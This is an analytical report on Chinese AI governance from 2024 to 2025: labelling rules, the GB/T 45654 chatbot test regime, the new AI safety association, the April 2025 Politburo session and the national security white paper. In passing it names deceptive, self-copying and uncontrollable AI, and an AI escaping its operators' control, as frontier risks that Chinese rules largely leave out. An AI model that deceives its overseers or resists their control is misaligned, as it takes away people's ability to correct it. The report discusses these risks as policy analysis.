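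The duty to label AI content predated the plenum. The deep synthesis rules had required labels on misleading AI content since January 2023, and TC260 published a practical guide to labelling generative AI content later that year. But China Media Project found in September 2024 that some major AI video companies removed every watermark for paying subscribers, and that the authorities seemed to tolerate this.

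The CAC released drafts of both the measures and the standard on 14 September 2024, according to CMS's *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling*. That was two months after the plenum and five days after TC260 called for labelling rules in its framework. The measures changed very little between the draft and the final version, according to Trivium China's *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025). The simplest explanation for the new rules is that the CAC was fixing an earlier rule that companies had ignored. If any part of the plenum resolution contributed, it was probably the promise to *improve* the management of generative AI, in the paragraph on culture and online opinion. The clause on an AI safety supervision system fits labelling much less well.

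### Testing a chatbot

In April 2025 China's standards authorities issued three recommended standards on generative AI. The main one, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) (GB/T 45654), was published on 25 April and took effect on 1 November. The Standardization Administration of China's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) covers the people who label training examples. The third standard covers the training data. Judging by its draft, which CSET translated as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, its definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

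GB/T 45654 is formally voluntary, but it is meant to support the filings and evaluations that regulators already require of public chatbots, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk. It applies to services offered to the public, regardless of model size.

The checks begin before training. The company samples each source of data, such as a website or an open dataset, and may not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection and discards any source that fails. It then filters everything that remains. Assessors check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data (text, images, audio or video) by hand, and at least 96% must be clean. They also check at least 10% of the data with software, and at least 98% of that must be clean.

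After training, the company tests the model's answers. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers 31 risks and is updated every month.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
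| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Health, privacy, reputation | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions and judge the answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 for software to judge. Each time, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. A model can therefore give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and pass. Because the pass mark applies to the whole sample, a model could fail every question on one risk and still pass if it did well on the others.

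A separate test covers refusals. The company must prepare 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second. It therefore cannot avoid political trouble by declining to talk about politics at all, and has to discuss the Party's subjects in an acceptable way.

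None of the 31 risks concerns a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, breaks into computers or resists human control. The closest are the promotion of terrorism and a catch-all category for other illegal content. The same tests would apply to a simple customer-service bot and to a model far more capable than any current one, whose greater abilities would probably help it pass.

These sample sizes and pass marks predate the July 2024 plenum. TC260 published them in its February 2024 document, and the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) repeated them in May.

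In February 2024 TC260 warned about deceptive and self-copying AI, and about the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The warnings came with no test or pass mark, but they were in a document that companies had to use. The drafters had removed them by May 2024 and did not restore them in the final standard of April 2025, which suggests that the plenum had not pushed the standard towards severe risks. TC260 may have decided that such risks belonged in its voluntary framework, where they appeared in September 2024. That would be reasonable for a committee with no agreed way to test for them, but it left them out of the document that companies use for their filings.

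The drafters did make other changes after the plenum, adding regular checks for backdoors (hidden flaws that an attacker can trigger), rules for models that run on users' own devices, and about 25 pages of assessment procedures. They also dropped a requirement to assess the supply of chips. These look like technical revisions by people who had received comments from industry. The companies on the drafting list include Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. In a note to its translation of the Standardization Administration's final text, CSET questions whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

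### A counterpart to foreign safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association made its debut on 11 February 2025 at an international AI summit in Paris. The summit's official list of side events called it the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Its eight members are all existing institutions:

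- Tsinghua University, which supplies the association's address and telephone number
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked think tank
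- the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research and industry-support body under MIIT

The association states on its website that its task is to represent China in dialogue and collaboration with similar institutions abroad. At the launch, the site was only in English. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found no sign that the association had its own staff, research teams or budget. Three of its members (CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy) evaluate models, in some cases for dangers such as advice on making hazardous chemicals. The association itself does not, and it has no regulatory power to demand a model for testing or delay a release. The British institute is not a regulator either, but it has its own staff to test models, and it began with about £50 million a year and more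 than 100 full-time employees.

The association's focus is closer to frontier risk than anything in GB/T 45654. In the document they presented in Paris, its organizers called for scientific agreement on red lines and, in the English version, for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version refers only to early warning, not thresholds. The association's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a wish to emphasize safety abroad while keeping development first at home.

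The association's official standing is vague. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced it in Paris, wrote that it had government support but did not say from which part of the government. Singer and colleagues suggest the NDRC, but only as a possibility. The loose structure was probably politically useful because several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become the national institute, and a coalition spared the government from choosing one of them.

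Some Chinese experts were interested in creating an AI safety institute shortly before the plenum. Britain and the United States had announced theirs at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and some well-connected Chinese experts wanted an equivalent. In June 2024, at a conference in Beijing, several Chinese panellists spoke favourably of the idea after the American-based researcher Max Tegmark raised it. That same month Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". Singer and colleagues report that some people took the plenum resolution as a sign that the leadership might treat frontier safety as a priority, so it may well have helped those lobbying for an institute.

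Events abroad probably mattered more. In November 2024 ten founding members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, held the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting, but China was not a member, and DigiChina thinks the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason. Three months later China had the association, which it could send to such meetings. The plenum's paragraph on opening up had also promised more international cooperation on AI, and the association fulfils that promise far better than the one about supervision. Sheehan had advised looking at such a body's mission and powers, and while the association's mission includes catastrophic risk, it received no powers.

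## April 2025: the Politburo study session on AI

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on "strengthening the development and supervision of artificial intelligence". It was the Politburo's second session on AI. The announced subject of the first, in October 2018, was the current status and trends of AI development, with no mention of supervision. The Chinese word for "supervision" in the 2025 subject was *jianguan*, which the Central Committee had used nine months earlier in its clause on an AI safety supervision system.

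Xinhua published a summary, or readout, the next day. The headline was an instruction to officials to persist in self-reliance, put applications first and promote the "healthy and orderly" development of AI. Risk appeared only in the text, where it had its own paragraph. Specialists outside China soon disagreed about whether that paragraph announced a change of policy.

### The lecturer

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. He works on computer vision and pattern recognition, which help machines interpret images and other signals. In 1986 he co-founded an institute that Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* calls China's first research institute devoted to AI. He later started a well-known competition for driverless cars. AI Safety in China notes that he had rarely talked about large language models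 in public.

The choice of lecturer is some evidence of what Xi wants. According to ChinaTalk, Party officials pick an expert and then work on the lecture with him until it fits the leader's priorities, with as many as three dress rehearsals. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare. If the April 2025 session took as long, preparation began around January, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek was attracting worldwide attention with its new models. ChinaTalk considers DeepSeek the obvious reason for the session, which is plausible, but the only evidence is the timing.

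### Six paragraphs

In the Chinese text, the summary of Xi's speech is about 750 characters long. The table shows how Xinhua divided them.

| Paragraph | Subject | Share of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview: AI as a "strategic technology", China's progress and its weaknesses | 25% |
| 2 | Basic research, high-end chips and basic software | 15% |
| 3 | AI in industry, computing power, data | 16% |
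| 4 | Policy support, education and talent | 16% |
| 5 | Risks, rules, monitoring and emergency response | 13% |
| 6 | International cooperation | 15% |

The paragraph on risk is the shortest, though the text gives regulation slightly more attention than that paragraph's length suggests. Xi also asks in the overview for better "regulatory mechanisms" for AI, and he says AI should develop in a "beneficial", "safe" and "fair" direction. Most of the text is still about building and using AI.

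In the overview, Xi also admits to "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technology, in CSIS's translation, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which several Western specialists worked from, does not include that sentence. To address these weaknesses, Xi wants China to concentrate its forces on chips and basic software and to build a hardware and software system it controls, as he says in the second paragraph.

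Much of this repeated what Xi had said in 2018, when he wanted core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" (DigiChina's *Translation*, 2018) and counted China's data and large market as advantages. But the 2018 readout did not mention chips by name or include international cooperation. According to Geopolitechs, Xi's call for companies to lead the innovation system was also new, since the state had traditionally relied on universities and research institutes.

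### The risk paragraph, line by line

In the first of the paragraph's two sentences, Xi says AI brings "unprecedented" opportunities and "unprecedented" risks and challenges. In the second, he tells officials to understand how AI is developing, speed up work on several kinds of rules, build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Most of these instructions have counterparts from 2018.

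| Element | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Near the end of a paragraph on public services and social governance | A separate paragraph |
| Description of the risks | "Potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| What officials should protect | The people's interests and national security | Not specified |
| Research | Study legal, ethical and social issues | Not mentioned |
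| Rules | Establish and improve laws, institutions and ethics | Speed up laws, policies, application norms and ethics |
| Practical measures | "Analysis and prevention" of risks | Technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |
| Aim | Safe, reliable and controllable AI | The same |

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought it unusual for such a high-level document to devote a whole paragraph to safety. The 2018 readout had a safety passage of about the same length, though not as a separate paragraph. Both are about 75 words long in English translation (DigiChina's for 2018, CSET's for 2025). The passage takes up a larger share of the 2025 readout mainly because that readout is shorter.

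The strongest new wording is "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase that, according to AI Safety in China, the government had never before used about AI. The Chinese is a little more precise than the English, because Xi calls the opportunities 前所未有 (never existed before) and the risks 前所未遇 (never encountered before). Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), the official English version, keeps this distinction by calling the opportunities "unprecedented" and the risks "not seen before".

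The Chinese phrase translated as "unprecedented risks" means that the risks are new, though an English reader may take it to mean that they are greater than any before. It could describe a new kind of telephone fraud as well as an AI system that escapes human control. A more revealing change in the same sentence is that AI "brings" risks in the 2025 wording, whereas the 2018 wording called them "potential".

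The demand for faster rules had a precedent, though it looks new compared with the 2018 readout. In January 2019, at a seminar on major risks for provincial and ministerial leaders, Xi asked officials to speed up legislation on AI, gene editing, driverless cars and several other technologies. CSIS's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks* has the text. Six years later, regulators had issued four sets of rules on algorithms and AI-made content, but China still had no general AI law. A group of legal scholars had published the third version of its own model law a few weeks before the session. The term "application norms" was new in 2025 and suggests rules for how people use AI in particular settings more than rules for training powerful models.

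The 2019 speech is also a precedent for part of the phrase about monitoring. In the sentence requesting legislation, Xi also called for an "early warning and monitoring system" for security in science and technology. The State Council's 2017 AI plan and the plenum resolution had similar wording, though the resolution did not apply it to AI specifically. Wagner and Zhou add two more precedents, the 2021 ethical norms and the national emergency plan of February 2025. Officials had therefore seen every part of the phrase before, but they had not seen the general secretary ask for all three measures together, specifically for AI.

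ChinaTalk links the phrase to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which had called for early warning of catastrophic AI risks two months earlier, and concludes that top leaders were beginning to listen to safety-minded experts such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. That may be right, but the same words are common in Chinese disaster planning, and Xue had lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019, so an official who had never heard of the association could easily have written them.

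Official media did not always repeat the language on monitoring and emergency response. A Xinhua article from July 2026, which collected Xi's guidance on AI before a conference in Shanghai, omitted that language but repeated the line on opportunities and risks and quoted him at length on chips, companies and education.

The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" is the oldest part of the risk paragraph and the hardest to interpret. Three paragraphs earlier, Xi uses the same word for "controllable" (可控) to describe hardware and software, meaning that China should not depend on foreign suppliers. In the risk paragraph, it could mean that too, or that people can stop a system that misbehaves.

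Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had used the slogan ten days before the session in an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. AI Safety in China takes this as a sign that he was worried about losing control of AI. Chen also complained in the essay that advanced countries were maliciously holding back latecomers, so he may also have been thinking of control over supplies.

The paragraph is neither broad nor frontier-focused by the criteria of trigger, risks and legal force. Xi does not say which systems officials should monitor, what would count as an emergency, or which harms he has in mind. His request for emergency response best fits severe incidents, but his request for application norms fits ordinary products, so regulators could quote the paragraph to support either a frontier-focused or a broad approach.

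### What the specialists made of it

Graham Webster of DigiChina gathered most of the specialists' reactions in the *Forum* on the session. Scott Singer, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the strongest claims. He described the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" as Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date and thought the instructions signalled "imminent regulatory action".

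In April 2025 Xi spoke about AI's risks in stronger terms than those of the closest earlier statement, which the Party issued after he chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission in May 2023. Xinhua attributed the 2025 remarks to him personally. The 2023 statement warned of risks from AI, but it also called for "dedicated efforts" to safeguard political security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI* (2023).

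Singer's forecast is harder to defend from the text of the readout, which contains no deadline. Xi had asked for faster AI legislation in 2019, but no general law followed. Rules that came out soon after the session are good evidence for the forecast only if they contain something new. For example, the main safety standard for generative AI was published on the day of the session, but its sample sizes and pass marks were more than a year old.

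Singer also argued that Xi had borrowed the term "global public good" from international statements on AI safety, such as one that scientists signed in Venice in 2024. The official English translation misled him. ChinaTalk points out that Xi said *international* public good (国际公共产品) and was describing the benefits of AI, whereas Xue and his colleagues had applied "global public good" to AI *safety*. In the readout, the sentence introduces a paragraph about helping developing countries acquire the technology. Xi was offering to share AI, and perhaps to sell it, which shows little about his interest in preventing disasters.

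The comparison with 2018 best supports Wagner and Zhou's view that Xi was giving existing priorities more emphasis. The aim is the same, the list of rules is nearly the same, and the practical measures had already appeared in lower-ranking documents. On their reading, the added emphasis could still have some effect, because officials in China pay attention to how strongly a leader repeats himself. In its newsletter, Concordia AI was slightly more hopeful than its two contributors to the forum, and thought the new wording might mean faster work on standards or regulations.

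Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed in seven years, despite great changes in the technology. She found no mention of generative AI, large language models, agents or general-purpose AI, and saw the choice of an "old-school" computer vision researcher as further evidence that the Politburo had no special interest in them. She acknowledged that this was a brief glimpse and that regulators had clearly noticed generative AI.

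She is right about the text, and in one respect the contrast is sharper than she made it, because the 2018 readout named a technique, deep learning, and the 2025 readout names none. But the omission cannot have come from unfamiliarity. Heide reported in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the Politburo's April 2023 readout was its first to call for developing general AI. Within weeks, Beijing's city government published plans to find computing power and data for companies training large models.

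Four days after the 2025 session, Xi visited a Shanghai start-up centre that focuses on large models. The general wording of the Politburo's summary therefore seems better explained by a wish to cover driverless cars, factory robots and chatbots alike than by indifference to large models.

Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute read the same text almost the opposite way from Toner. She saw Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research as part of a wider pattern in which policymakers tacitly accept artificial general intelligence, as long as it is useful and has basic safeguards. The sentence she quoted is about how scientists work, so it is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

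Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society had less to say about danger. Loke thought the session confirmed that China believes it can win its competition with the United States by spreading AI through the economy, without racing to build artificial general intelligence. Applications did move from one theme among several in the body of the 2018 readout to the headline in 2025. But when Xi came to details, he put basic research and chips first, and he didn't mention general AI. The readout shows that he wanted AI used widely, but not that he had decided against the race.

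Triolo read the passage on chips as a direct response to American export controls, and thought it showed that the leadership regarded falling behind in AI as an existential threat. His summary was "Game on for AI supremacy". But the readout does not mention the United States, and Xi had been more open about rivalry in 2018, when he spoke of gaining the initiative in "global science and technology competition".

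Triolo bases his case on the circumstances, which support it. Earlier the same day, the Politburo had discussed the economy and used the phrase "international economy and trade struggle", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Stabilization and 'Struggle'*. "Struggle" is a strong word in Party documents, and the leaders were then facing new American tariffs and limits on the chips they could buy. They probably still had these pressures in mind during the study session.

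Loke and Triolo explained most of the readout, and Singer and the two Concordia analysts explained about an eighth of it. Xi could have wanted to catch up with the United States, put AI to work in factories and have an alarm system in case something went wrong, all at the same time. Nothing in the readout shows what he would give up for safety if these aims conflicted.

### What happened in the room

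A study session lasts about two hours, according to ChinaTalk, but Xinhua's account of Xi's speech would take three or four minutes to read aloud. The readout records that Zheng lectured and made suggestions, and that the Politburo members listened carefully and discussed them. It omits what he suggested, who asked questions, and whether anyone disagreed.

This makes it risky to infer that a topic was not discussed because the record doesn't mention it or because it lies outside the lecturer's field. In July 2025, three months after the session, Zheng warned at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that once AI takes charge of its own training, it could develop beyond what humans can predict and control. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), he had not previously spoken publicly about frontier AI safety. He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April or taken up the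 subject afterwards.

Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session covered severe risks from the most advanced models, because national security experts and the people who write China's standards were already discussing them. In February, one such expert, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, had argued in a journal managed by the *People's Daily* that existential risks from AI belonged on the national security agenda.

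A readout is also poor evidence of when the leaders made up their minds. If the staff spent months preparing the lecture, they had probably settled the main lines of Xi's remarks before the session. According to ChinaTalk, the leader usually uses study sessions to broadcast a view he already holds. The consequences can take much longer to appear. The Politburo studied blockchain, the technology behind digital currencies, in 2019, and MIIT quoted that session in a policy document two years later. In his published remarks on AI, Xi did not say which ministry should build the monitoring and emergency systems, or by when.

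## May 2025: AI in the national security white paper

On 12 May 2025, seventeen days after the Politburo session, the Chinese government published its first white paper devoted to national security. The State Council Information Office's *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) lists AI among twenty fields of national security, along with food, nuclear materials and the deep sea. The document is not binding. The government has issued 173 white papers since 1991 for readers at home and abroad, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*. White papers are better evidence of how the leadership wants people to think about a subject than of what regulators will do next.

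### The holistic national security concept

Xi introduced his doctrine, the holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观), on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's Central National Security Commission. Its main idea is that dangers an army cannot fight may do as much harm as a military defeat. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025) quotes the fields Xi named that day, which included politics, the military, the economy, culture, technology, information, ecology and nuclear security, but he did not mention AI.

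Xi also ranked the fields of security in the speech, which Tsinghua University (2023) excerpted for a national security education day. He made the people's security the purpose, political security the root, economic security the foundation, and military, cultural and social security the safeguards. The white paper repeats this formula but adds technology to the safeguards.

Political security means the Party's hold on power and the survival of the socialist system. The white paper calls it the "lifeline" of national security and says officials should plan for every other field with it in mind. They must also stop non-political risks from turning into political ones. A food scandal or a bank failure is therefore a security problem both because of the damage it does and because of the anger it may cause.

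Under the doctrine, officials are also supposed to pursue "development and security" together. The white paper calls development the "primary task" and national security the "top priority". It also repeats the Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security (不发展是最大的不安全), which the official translation softens to "stagnation leads to insecurity". Officials can therefore cite the doctrine to support either holding back a powerful AI model or releasing it.

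### How AI joined the list

The Politburo was already treating AI as a field of security in November 2021, when it reviewed the National Security Strategy for 2021–2025. Xinhua's Chinese report of the meeting says the leaders asked for better governance of biosafety, cybersecurity, data security and AI security, in a sentence that begins with COVID-19. The meeting took place a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot explain why the leaders included AI. The strategy might explain it, but the European Values Center's *Security with Chinese Characteristics in the New Era* notes that China has never published the document.

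The Central National Security Commission discussed AI in May 2023, and in July 2024 the plenum put its clause on AI in the security section of its resolution. Yet the Party's study guide to that resolution left AI off its list of sixteen security fields. The white paper lists AI nineteenth of twenty fields, between biology and data.

The white paper cites no decision that added AI to the list of national security fields. It says only that the scope of national security "adjusts dynamically" as the country develops. The Politburo's 2021 statement is therefore the best authority for treating AI as a security field. The white paper made the longer list public but gave no one new legal powers.

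### Six passages on AI

AI comes up in five of the six chapters. The table covers every passage in which the drafters name it.

| Place in the white paper | What the drafters write about AI | Risks they name there |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter I, the state of the world | AI, quantum technology and biotechnology are advancing faster | Risks that are hard to foresee, with effects on national security, social stability and the global security order |
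| Chapter II, scope of the concept | AI is one of twenty fields | None |
| Chapter III, high-quality development | China is making early moves in AI and quantum information | Foreign "chokeholds" on important technologies |
| Chapter III, emerging fields | China is building a system to supervise and assess AI safety | Technology outrunning its governance; new problems for security, society and ethics |
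| Chapter IV, development and security | China is speeding up legislation on AI, biotechnology and autonomous driving | Technology as a "double-edged sword"; tensions over jobs and fairness |
| Chapter V, international security | China wants an open, non-discriminatory environment for AI and has promoted cooperation at the United Nations | Walls, decoupling and discrimination between countries |

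The fourth passage matters most for oversight. Its heading covers cybersecurity, data security and AI. The white paper calls the system 人工智能安全监管和评估体系, the term the State Council used in its 2017 AI plan, rather than using the plenum's slightly different wording. In the official English translation, China "has established" this system, which would mean that officials had carried out the plenum's instruction within ten months. The Chinese verb has no tense and can equally mean that China is building the system, which is more believable because Xi had only just asked for AI monitoring and emergency response.

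The white paper gives less detail on AI than on data security, which it covers in the same paragraph. For data security, it cites a statute and six mechanisms, including monitoring and early warning, emergency response and security reviews. Its one sentence on AI mentions supervision and assessment, and protective measures covering people, technology, equipment and management, but names no agency, test or deadline.

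The promise of legislation was not new either. The three examples are nearly the same as those Xi gave in 2019 when he asked for faster legislation.

The white paper does not mention loss of control, AI-assisted biological weapons, generative AI or large models. It also omits Xi's phrase about "unprecedented" AI risks, perhaps because most of the text was finished before the April session. It favours "tiered and categorized management" for emerging technologies in general, which could mean heavier duties for the most capable models. But it sets no tiers, and the six passages do not distinguish frontier models from other AI products.

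The headline of Trivium China's *New white paper makes AI central to natsec* (2025) overstates AI's role. AI is clearly part of the white paper, but Taiwan, the Party's rule and pressure from abroad get far more space.

### What the security label changes

More of the state can now claim a say in AI. Trivium China's *Feeling AInsecure* (2023) explains that the Central National Security Commission coordinates security policy between Party and state bodies and advises the Politburo. Xi's deputies on the commission include the premier, Li Qiang, and the head of the legislature, Zhao Leji. By May 2023, local Party committees had national security systems in nearly the whole country, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the commission's meeting that month. An AI question that reaches the commission involves officials beyond the CAC, MIIT and the standards committees, which had previously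 handled most such questions.

The security services also have a claim to a role in AI supervision. The Ministry of Public Security had already co-signed the labelling rules. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had written about controllable AI in April 2025 and discussed AI again in a 2026 essay. The white paper doesn't give either ministry a new task, but it makes both harder to exclude from AI policy.

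The label also makes American technology controls a kind of AI safety problem. In its survey of domestic risks, the full Chinese edition of the white paper acknowledges that other countries still control some of China's core technologies (受制于人). The official English version omits this clause. Elsewhere, the white paper calls the right to development a red line of national security, objects to the "abuse" of export controls and accuses unnamed countries of waging a technology war. TC260 had already followed the same logic when it listed foreign chip restrictions as an AI risk.

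This worry predates the current AI boom. The Center for Strategic Translation describes how Party planners came to fear that hostile foreigners could use technology as leverage over China's growth, and how American export controls then seemed to prove them right. At the 2021 meeting where it mentioned AI security, the Politburo also called for self-reliance in technology. Xinmei Shen of the *South China Morning Post* reported the meeting mainly as a response to tensions with Washington.

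The holistic concept groups together AI problems that need different tests and repairs, such as a chatbot's forbidden answer about Party history, a leak of users' conversations and an AI system that its operators cannot shut down. It does so because the first touches ideology, the second data and the third public safety, and any of them could end in a loss of confidence in the Party. The white paper says officials should prevent "cross-infection" (交叉感染) between risks in different fields.

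Such a broad category can be useful to a government that wants one chain of command in a crisis, but it also makes it hard to tell what an official means by an AI security success. A ministry could report great progress after removing political content from chatbots, without having tested a single model for dangerous abilities.

### Does a security frame help with severe risks?

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have some reason to welcome the national security label. National security is one of the few subjects on which Chinese officials are expected to prepare for disasters that have never happened. The white paper tells them to watch for "black swan" events and to give priority to risks that could derail China's rise. At the 2023 commission meeting, the leaders asked for "extreme-case thinking" (极限思维), real-time monitoring and timely warning. They were speaking about security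 in general, but an adviser seeking money for research on runaway AI can use these words without inventing a new category. Lu Chuanying did something similar in his February 2025 article on existential risks.

Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, counts prevention among the lasting elements of the doctrine. A regulator with a preventive mandate would have grounds to inspect an AI laboratory before the laboratory offers a service to the public and the 2023 measures begin to apply.

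The white paper covers biosafety and nuclear safety right after AI, and its approach to them offers a model for supervising AI. For biosafety, it describes emergency plans and control from beginning to end. For nuclear safety, it describes supervision of the entire chain, from facilities and materials to activities. If officials treated frontier models the same way, they would supervise training and internal use as well as public release. However, the white paper does not say this about AI, and a neighbouring paragraph is weak evidence that officials will take this approach.

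Chinese experts have also discussed distant dangers under the word *anquan* since before large language models were well known. An early AI security white paper from an influential Chinese think tank, which DigiChina translated in 2019, mentions Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the involvement of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in debates about AI.

The opposing argument is that a security frame focuses officials on regime survival and foreign threats, because the doctrine was built to address them. Greitens describes political and regime security as central to the doctrine. The Center for Strategic Translation traces the doctrine to Mao's warnings that Western powers would try to bring down communist states from within, and to the Party's study of the Soviet collapse. According to the Center, China was spending more on internal security than on its military by 2022.

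Official statements on AI fit this account. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* reports that the commission's May 2023 statement paired AI with political security. When the white paper came out, Cui's article in the state-run *China Daily*, *Key role of national security stressed* (2025), opened with external threats and the "anti-China forces" that want to contain and divide the country. The Diplomat's *China's 2025 National Security White Paper* (2025) highlights the Party's "absolute" leadership and predicts that this leadership will extend to many more domains.

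Chinese scholars sometimes take a similar approach. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan's (2025) article on China's plan for global AI safety governance, *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践*, organizes the subject around Xi's ideas on international security. It lists faster development of China's own AI first among the steps the country has taken to make AI safer, and a safety framework second.

One reply is that the doctrine has always covered dangers that don't involve an enemy, such as floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. The white paper reports 21,800 workplace accidents in 2024, nine of them major, with both figures down from the year before. Officials can therefore treat an accident at a Chinese company as a security matter, and an AI system escaping its operators' control would be that sort of accident.

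But the reply also shows that AI lacked what workplace safety has, namely inspectors, severity categories and a yearly count that can embarrass a minister. The white paper reports no AI incidents and no count of models tested. Without such information, an official who has to decide which AI dangers deserve attention will probably follow the doctrine's ranking, which puts political security first. The existing tools also favor that ranking, since the main test for chatbots covers political content but not loss of control.

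The likely effect therefore varies among severe risks. A terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen, or a foreign state that uses it to attack the power grid, is easy to treat as a security threat. A dangerous model from a leading Chinese laboratory is much harder to treat that way, because the laboratory also helps China respond to American pressure, and slowing it down could itself harm China's security. As of May 2025, the official texts support the sceptics better. The hopeful argument rests mostly on what experts might persuade officials to do with the doctrine.

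In January 2026 the state-linked think tank CAICT wrote in its report on AI safety governance that AI was harder to test than networks or data, that defences were still experimental and that traditional management mechanisms did not suit AI well.

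## July to December 2025: the AI Plus policy, the second framework and the Cybersecurity Law

In August 2025, four months after the Politburo session, the State Council copied Xi's request for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word into a national policy. The request is in the last of the policy's fourteen items. Most of the other items are about getting people and companies to use AI, and the only numerical targets are for adoption.

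Three other texts on AI safety came out in the same half-year. The organizers of a conference in Shanghai published an action plan for international cooperation in July, TC260 issued the second version of its safety framework in September, and the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October. TC260's framework went furthest on severe risks, but companies do not have to follow it. The new AI article also gives developers no new duties, although the amended law is binding.

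### The July action plan

The World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai with strong government backing, ran from 26 to 28 July 2025. Its organizers published a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals for cooperation between countries. Concordia AI picks out these proposals on safety:

- risk assessments, measures suited to each risk, and emergency response
- shared platforms for safety tests whose results other countries would accept
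- a global system for exchanging information about threats
- more research on safety, transparency and interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers)
- ways to trace misuse
- a compliance system and technical safety guidelines for open-source AI

The organizers issued the plan in the conference's name, and no government body publicly took responsibility for carrying it out. Concordia AI therefore considers the plan's practical effect uncertain. Much of the plan also depends on other governments, since China cannot make them accept its test results.

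Premier Li Qiang opened the conference by proposing a global AI cooperation organization, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. He also said that humans should always control AI. Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of his speech at the 2024 conference. That speech came shortly before the Third Plenum, so his messages show little influence from either the plenum or the April session.

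Huo Fupeng, an NDRC official, told the conference that several institutions had set up the China AI Safety and Development Association "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before. His remark makes it somewhat more likely that the NDRC was the association's unnamed backer.

### AI Plus

In its opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, or AI Plus, the State Council (2025) told ministries and provincial governments to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The opinions were approved on 31 July, according to SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+”Action Plan*. The State Council published them on 26 August.

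The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials have no numerical target for safety. The State Council does not define the penetration rate, which could be a share of people, companies or devices, so officials have some freedom in how they measure it.

Six of the fourteen items cover the six fields, and the other eight cover what AI needs in order to spread, such as data, computing power and trained people. Most of the safety provisions are in items 13 and 14. Item 13 begins with state investment and financial support. The State Council then asks officials to refine laws and ethical codes, advance legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, and "optimize" the system of security assessments and filings. For a chatbot company with a pending filing, "optimize" could mean either closer scrutiny or less paperwork.

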